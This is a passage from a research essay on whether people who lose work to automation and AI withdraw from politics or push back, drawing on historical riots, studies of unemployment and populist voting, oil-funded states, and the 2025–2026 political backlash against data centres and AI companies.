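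The riots have two weaknesses as evidence about the loss-of-meaning claim. The labourers were losing the money they needed to get through the winter, which a public dividend would have replaced. And about three-quarters of the parishes with a known machine had no riot, so revolt was not the usual response even among hungry people with a machine to blame.

The rioters made some gains. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article on AI and political violence from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites research finding that machine-breaking delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties. Other historians link the unrest to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. But the army put down the riots, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

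### Youth unemployment and unrest

Evidence from modern countries is less consistent. Azeng and Yogo's *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries* (2013) covers 24 countries between 1980 and 2010 and finds more instability where more young people were out of work. In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), Campante and Chor argue that educated people with poor job prospects have the skills to organise and little to lose by it. This would describe many graduates shut out of the careers they trained for.

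*Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), a study of insurgency in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines by Berman, Callen and colleagues, found that districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces. The researchers suggest that poor people may have been more willing to sell information about insurgents, or that security measures which reduced violence also hurt the local economy. Armed insurgency differs greatly from street protest, but the result shows that having many unemployed young men does not automatically lead to violence.

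### The wish to matter

*Significance-Quest Theory* (2022), by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, argues that people need to feel that they count, and that humiliation or failure makes them look for ways to restore that feeling. Whether this leads to violence also depends on a narrative that presents violence as honourable and a network of people who believe that narrative. Someone with a different narrative and different friends might satisfy the same need by coaching a football team or running for office.

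The theory predicts that someone who has lost significance will act in response, which contradicts the claim that such people withdraw. If the theory is right, the translator might be more likely to join a campaign against machine translation than to stay at home.

Tests of the theory give it partial support. *Quest for significance and violent extremism* (2017) examined 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered social rejection or economic losses, such as failure at work, were more likely to have used violence. However, everyone in the sample was an offender, so the study can't show how many people who suffer such losses never break the law. Jasko, Webber and colleagues found in *Social Context Moderates the Effects of Quest for Significance on Violent Extremism* (2019) that the wish for significance was more closely linked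 to support for violence among people in radical surroundings.

Across 84 studies of the theory, 74 had findings that supported its predictions and 29 had findings that contradicted them, with some studies having both. Contradictory findings were most common for the prediction most relevant here, that losing significance leads to extremism. Extremists are also very rare. *Beyond Misuse* acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people share the grievances it describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on a grievance about AI. The theory may explain who becomes violent, but it can't predict what most people who feel useless will do.

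### Robots and the radical right

People exposed to automation have most often expressed anger by voting. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each district's exposure much as the studies of robots and health did. More exposed districts gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

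District results can't show which residents changed their votes, so the same researchers also studied individuals. A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because someone a robot replaced may now drive a taxi. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore predicted which jobs each person would probably have held before automation and how easily robots could do those jobs. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for other explanations such as hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

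The 2019 study also found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and less confident in their own political influence. In the threshold model, this lack of confidence is a reason to stop taking part. Yet some of these people evidently kept voting, and chose a party that promised to upset a system they no longer trusted. Hopelessness about ordinary politics can therefore lead to backlash as well as withdrawal.

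*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) adds a reason to think the response changes over time. Kurer followed workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland and found that support for right-wing populists came mainly from people who still held threatened routine jobs, rather than from those who had lost them. If AI has the same effect, a backlash could be strongest while people fear for their jobs and still have leverage, then weaken once the jobs have gone. Politicians could then mistake a discouraged public for a satisfied one, which would endanger the public's long-term influence.

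People who gain from technology also respond politically. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) found that British workers who benefited from computers at work became more likely to vote, and to vote for the party in power. A technology that helps some people and harms others could raise turnout among those it helps while those it harms lose interest in politics.

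There is little evidence on AI itself. Jacobs found no link between expecting AI to take one's job and favouring right-wing or populist parties. This may be because workers don't connect AI with those parties' usual themes, or because the parties haven't yet taken up the issue.

### Why some people act and others stay at home

The most important difference is probably whether people have someone to blame. Farm labourers in 1830 knew which farmer owned the threshing machine, and the message that moved unemployed Americans blamed a government. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI makes blame harder to assign, because a decision that hurts someone may come from a system whose designers never heard of that person. The article calls this an "accountability gap" and predicts that anger will shift to visible targets, such as company executives, data centres and the local politicians who approve them.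 If there is no visible target, people may blame themselves, as some rejected graduates may already do.

Automation tends to weaken the organisations through which people turn shared anger into pressure. Across 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell more in regions with more exposure to robots, mainly because jobs moved from unionised industries to others. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Piero Stanig suggests that the decline of unions partly explains why the backlash in Europe went to the right. As unions declined, people who had relied on them may have had nowhere else to take their grievances.

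People must also believe that action can work, and they learn this mainly by seeing it work. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Dockworkers on the East Coast struck for three days in 2024 and later won a contract that restricts port automation. Both groups won these limits while they could still stop work their employers needed. Among office workers whose tasks AI now does, few have seen anyone in their own trade do the same.

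Income support seems to remove a cause of revolt, but also to give people the security to take part in politics. *The Welfare State, Turnout, and the Economy* (1992) examined national elections in 29 countries and concluded that hard times raised turnout where the welfare state was very weak or very developed, and lowered it in between. Perhaps people with no safety net are desperate enough to vote, while people with a strong one expect the state to respond. If so, a small dividend might produce more apathy than a generous one, but 29 countries is a small sample for such a complicated pattern.

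### People the state supports but does not need

Oil-funded states are the nearest real example of governments that can support their citizens without needing their work or taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He proposed that oil money lets their governments buy off opposition with low taxes and generous spending, and pay for large security forces. People who depend on the state for their livelihood also have less opportunity to form independent groups.

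Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may have been undemocratic before anyone found it, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the same data show oil having a harmful effect on democracy from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. After governments nationalised the industry, rulers received the money themselves. If this is right, oil harms democracy when it gives rulers an income of their own, and automated firms could do the same if a government owned or heavily taxed them.

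Researchers have also tested whether people demand less of a government that doesn't tax them. In an experiment in Indonesia, Laura Paler (2013) found that people who thought of public money as their taxes were more willing to monitor the government than people who thought of it as a windfall. But de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019) found no such difference in *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda*. People there seemed to regard the oil money as theirs too.

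Kuwait shows that people supported by the state can still be politically active. Most working citizens have government jobs, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Early in 2011, while protests spread through the Arab world, the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free food. That November, protesters stormed the parliament building over alleged corruption, and the prime minister resigned. In 2024, however, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

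Kuwaitis therefore lost much of their formal voice even though many of them had used it vigorously. This fits the gradual disempowerment thesis better than the loss-of-meaning claim. Oil workers still have leverage. When they went on strike in 2016, the country's output at first fell by more than half. If AI ran the wells, they would lose that leverage too.

Alaska is a more hopeful case. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built with oil money. When the state government asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings, more than four in five said no. Alaskans already had a democracy when the dividend began, and they used it to protect the money. Norway also had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. But both places still need workers and taxpayers, so they don't show that such institutions would survive once people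 are no longer needed.

In *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), Ross argued that oil wealth keeps women out of paid work by raising household incomes and shrinking the industries that would have hired them. As a result, fewer women meet at work, organise and press for political rights. His critics attribute more of the pattern to religion and culture. If Ross is right, being kept at home in comfort was enough to reduce women's influence in oil-rich countries, even without a loss of hope.

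### The backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026

Amodei's warning of unrest has only partly come true, and most of the anger so far has gone into local campaigns and elections. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, quotes a report by the research firm Data Center Watch that counted hundreds of local groups opposing data centres in 42 American states by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Malaysia had its first protest at a data-centre construction site. AFP's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026) describes a protest featuring robots that an initiative called Democratism held in Poland in September to start a debate about AI and jobs.

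In the American midterm elections in November, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a J.P. Morgan analysis cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Politicians had noticed voters' mood. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (*The AI Election*, 2026) counted 136 races for federal office or state governor in which Democrats or their allies advertised on holding technology companies to account. It had found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024.

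AI companies and their investors also put $79 million into 68 congressional races through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of the candidates (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups linked to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

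Parts of the industry also spent against each other. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Although both candidates wanted to regulate AI, a dispute between AI investors and an AI company dominated the spending.

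The midterms are limited evidence of how voters feel about AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records in favour of faster AI development. But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who won had similar records, and voters often punish the president's party at midterms. A Democratic consultant told the magazine that the election was "about costs and corruption". Many people who voted against data centres were probably thinking of their electricity bills, and few of them had lost a job to AI.

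Workplaces have seen less resistance. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes some American technology workers who have spoken out or joined unions. But unions as a whole have not led the opposition, and many see reasons to support the industry, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026). Construction workers, for example, have an interest in building data centres. The lack of union leadership is a serious gap because workers can bargain over which decisions AI makes in a company, which a vote on a data centre site cannot settle.

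Violence has been rare but more serious than a year earlier. In April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. New details about the man's mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes anarchist sabotage in Europe, including an arson attack on an AI data-centre site near Paris and an attack on Berlin's power cables that cut off electricity to 45,000 homes. Lubrano attributes these incidents mainly to individuals and small cells, not to a coordinated campaign.

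The motives that attackers or investigators have described concern human extinction, surveillance, war, the environment and a local building project. Lubrano includes loss of meaning among the grievances behind anti-technology violence, but it hardly appears in these cases, so they are poor evidence that people who feel superfluous become violent.

By December 2026 people had mobilised, at least in the United States. This does not yet test the withdrawal claim properly, because most of these voters and protesters still have jobs, and Kurer's evidence suggests that people are readiest to fight before they lose them. A lively campaign also doesn't show who has stayed at home. *Beyond Misuse* cites a March 2026 poll in which unfavourable views of AI outnumbered favourable ones by 44 points among Americans aged 18 to 34 and by 41 points among women aged 18 to 49, while men over 50 were slightly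 favourable. Younger Americans vote far less than older ones, so the groups that most dislike AI may have the least say over it.

### How the response could change the pace of automation

Public resistance can slow AI. Cameron quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who expects political opposition to mean longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays for data centres, though she adds that earlier attempts to slow construction were temporary or made little progress. Economists at the Peterson Institute have described a future in which regulation and public scepticism keep AI from spreading everywhere, so its effect on jobs stays manageable. Fear of protest can have a similar effect before anyone protests. In nineteenth-century Oxfordshire, one farmer had so many unemployed labourers to deal with that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of using a plough.

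Having fewer data centres would not necessarily leave more decisions to people. A hospital in a town that has banned data centres can still use an AI system in another state to decide which patients to treat first. To keep such decisions, people have to take part in hospital boards, procurement committees and union negotiations, which are dull and attract far fewer campaigners than a building site does. If people withdrew from this work, decisions would pass to AI faster and without conflict, because an official who can't find anyone to serve on a committee has a good reason to use an AI system instead.

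Legislatures can also resist if enough voters are paying attention. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future still wants national rules that would override state laws, so the states' power to regulate AI depends on continued public attention.

Revolt could backfire. After strikes by cotton spinners in the 1820s, Manchester mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that would need fewer spinners, and he built the self-acting mule. Violence also gives the authorities a reason to monitor peaceful critics. A summary in OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) describes government surveillance of people who had expressed concerns about AI, and warns that it could infringe their rights. Companies may monitor critics too. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance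 system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was building a system to follow activism against AI.

Attacks on local officials could do the most direct damage. The Indianapolis councillor held the kind of office that gives people a say in what happens near their homes, and few people want such a job if it puts their family in danger. If enough officials resign, a few angry people will have emptied the same institutions that widespread apathy would.
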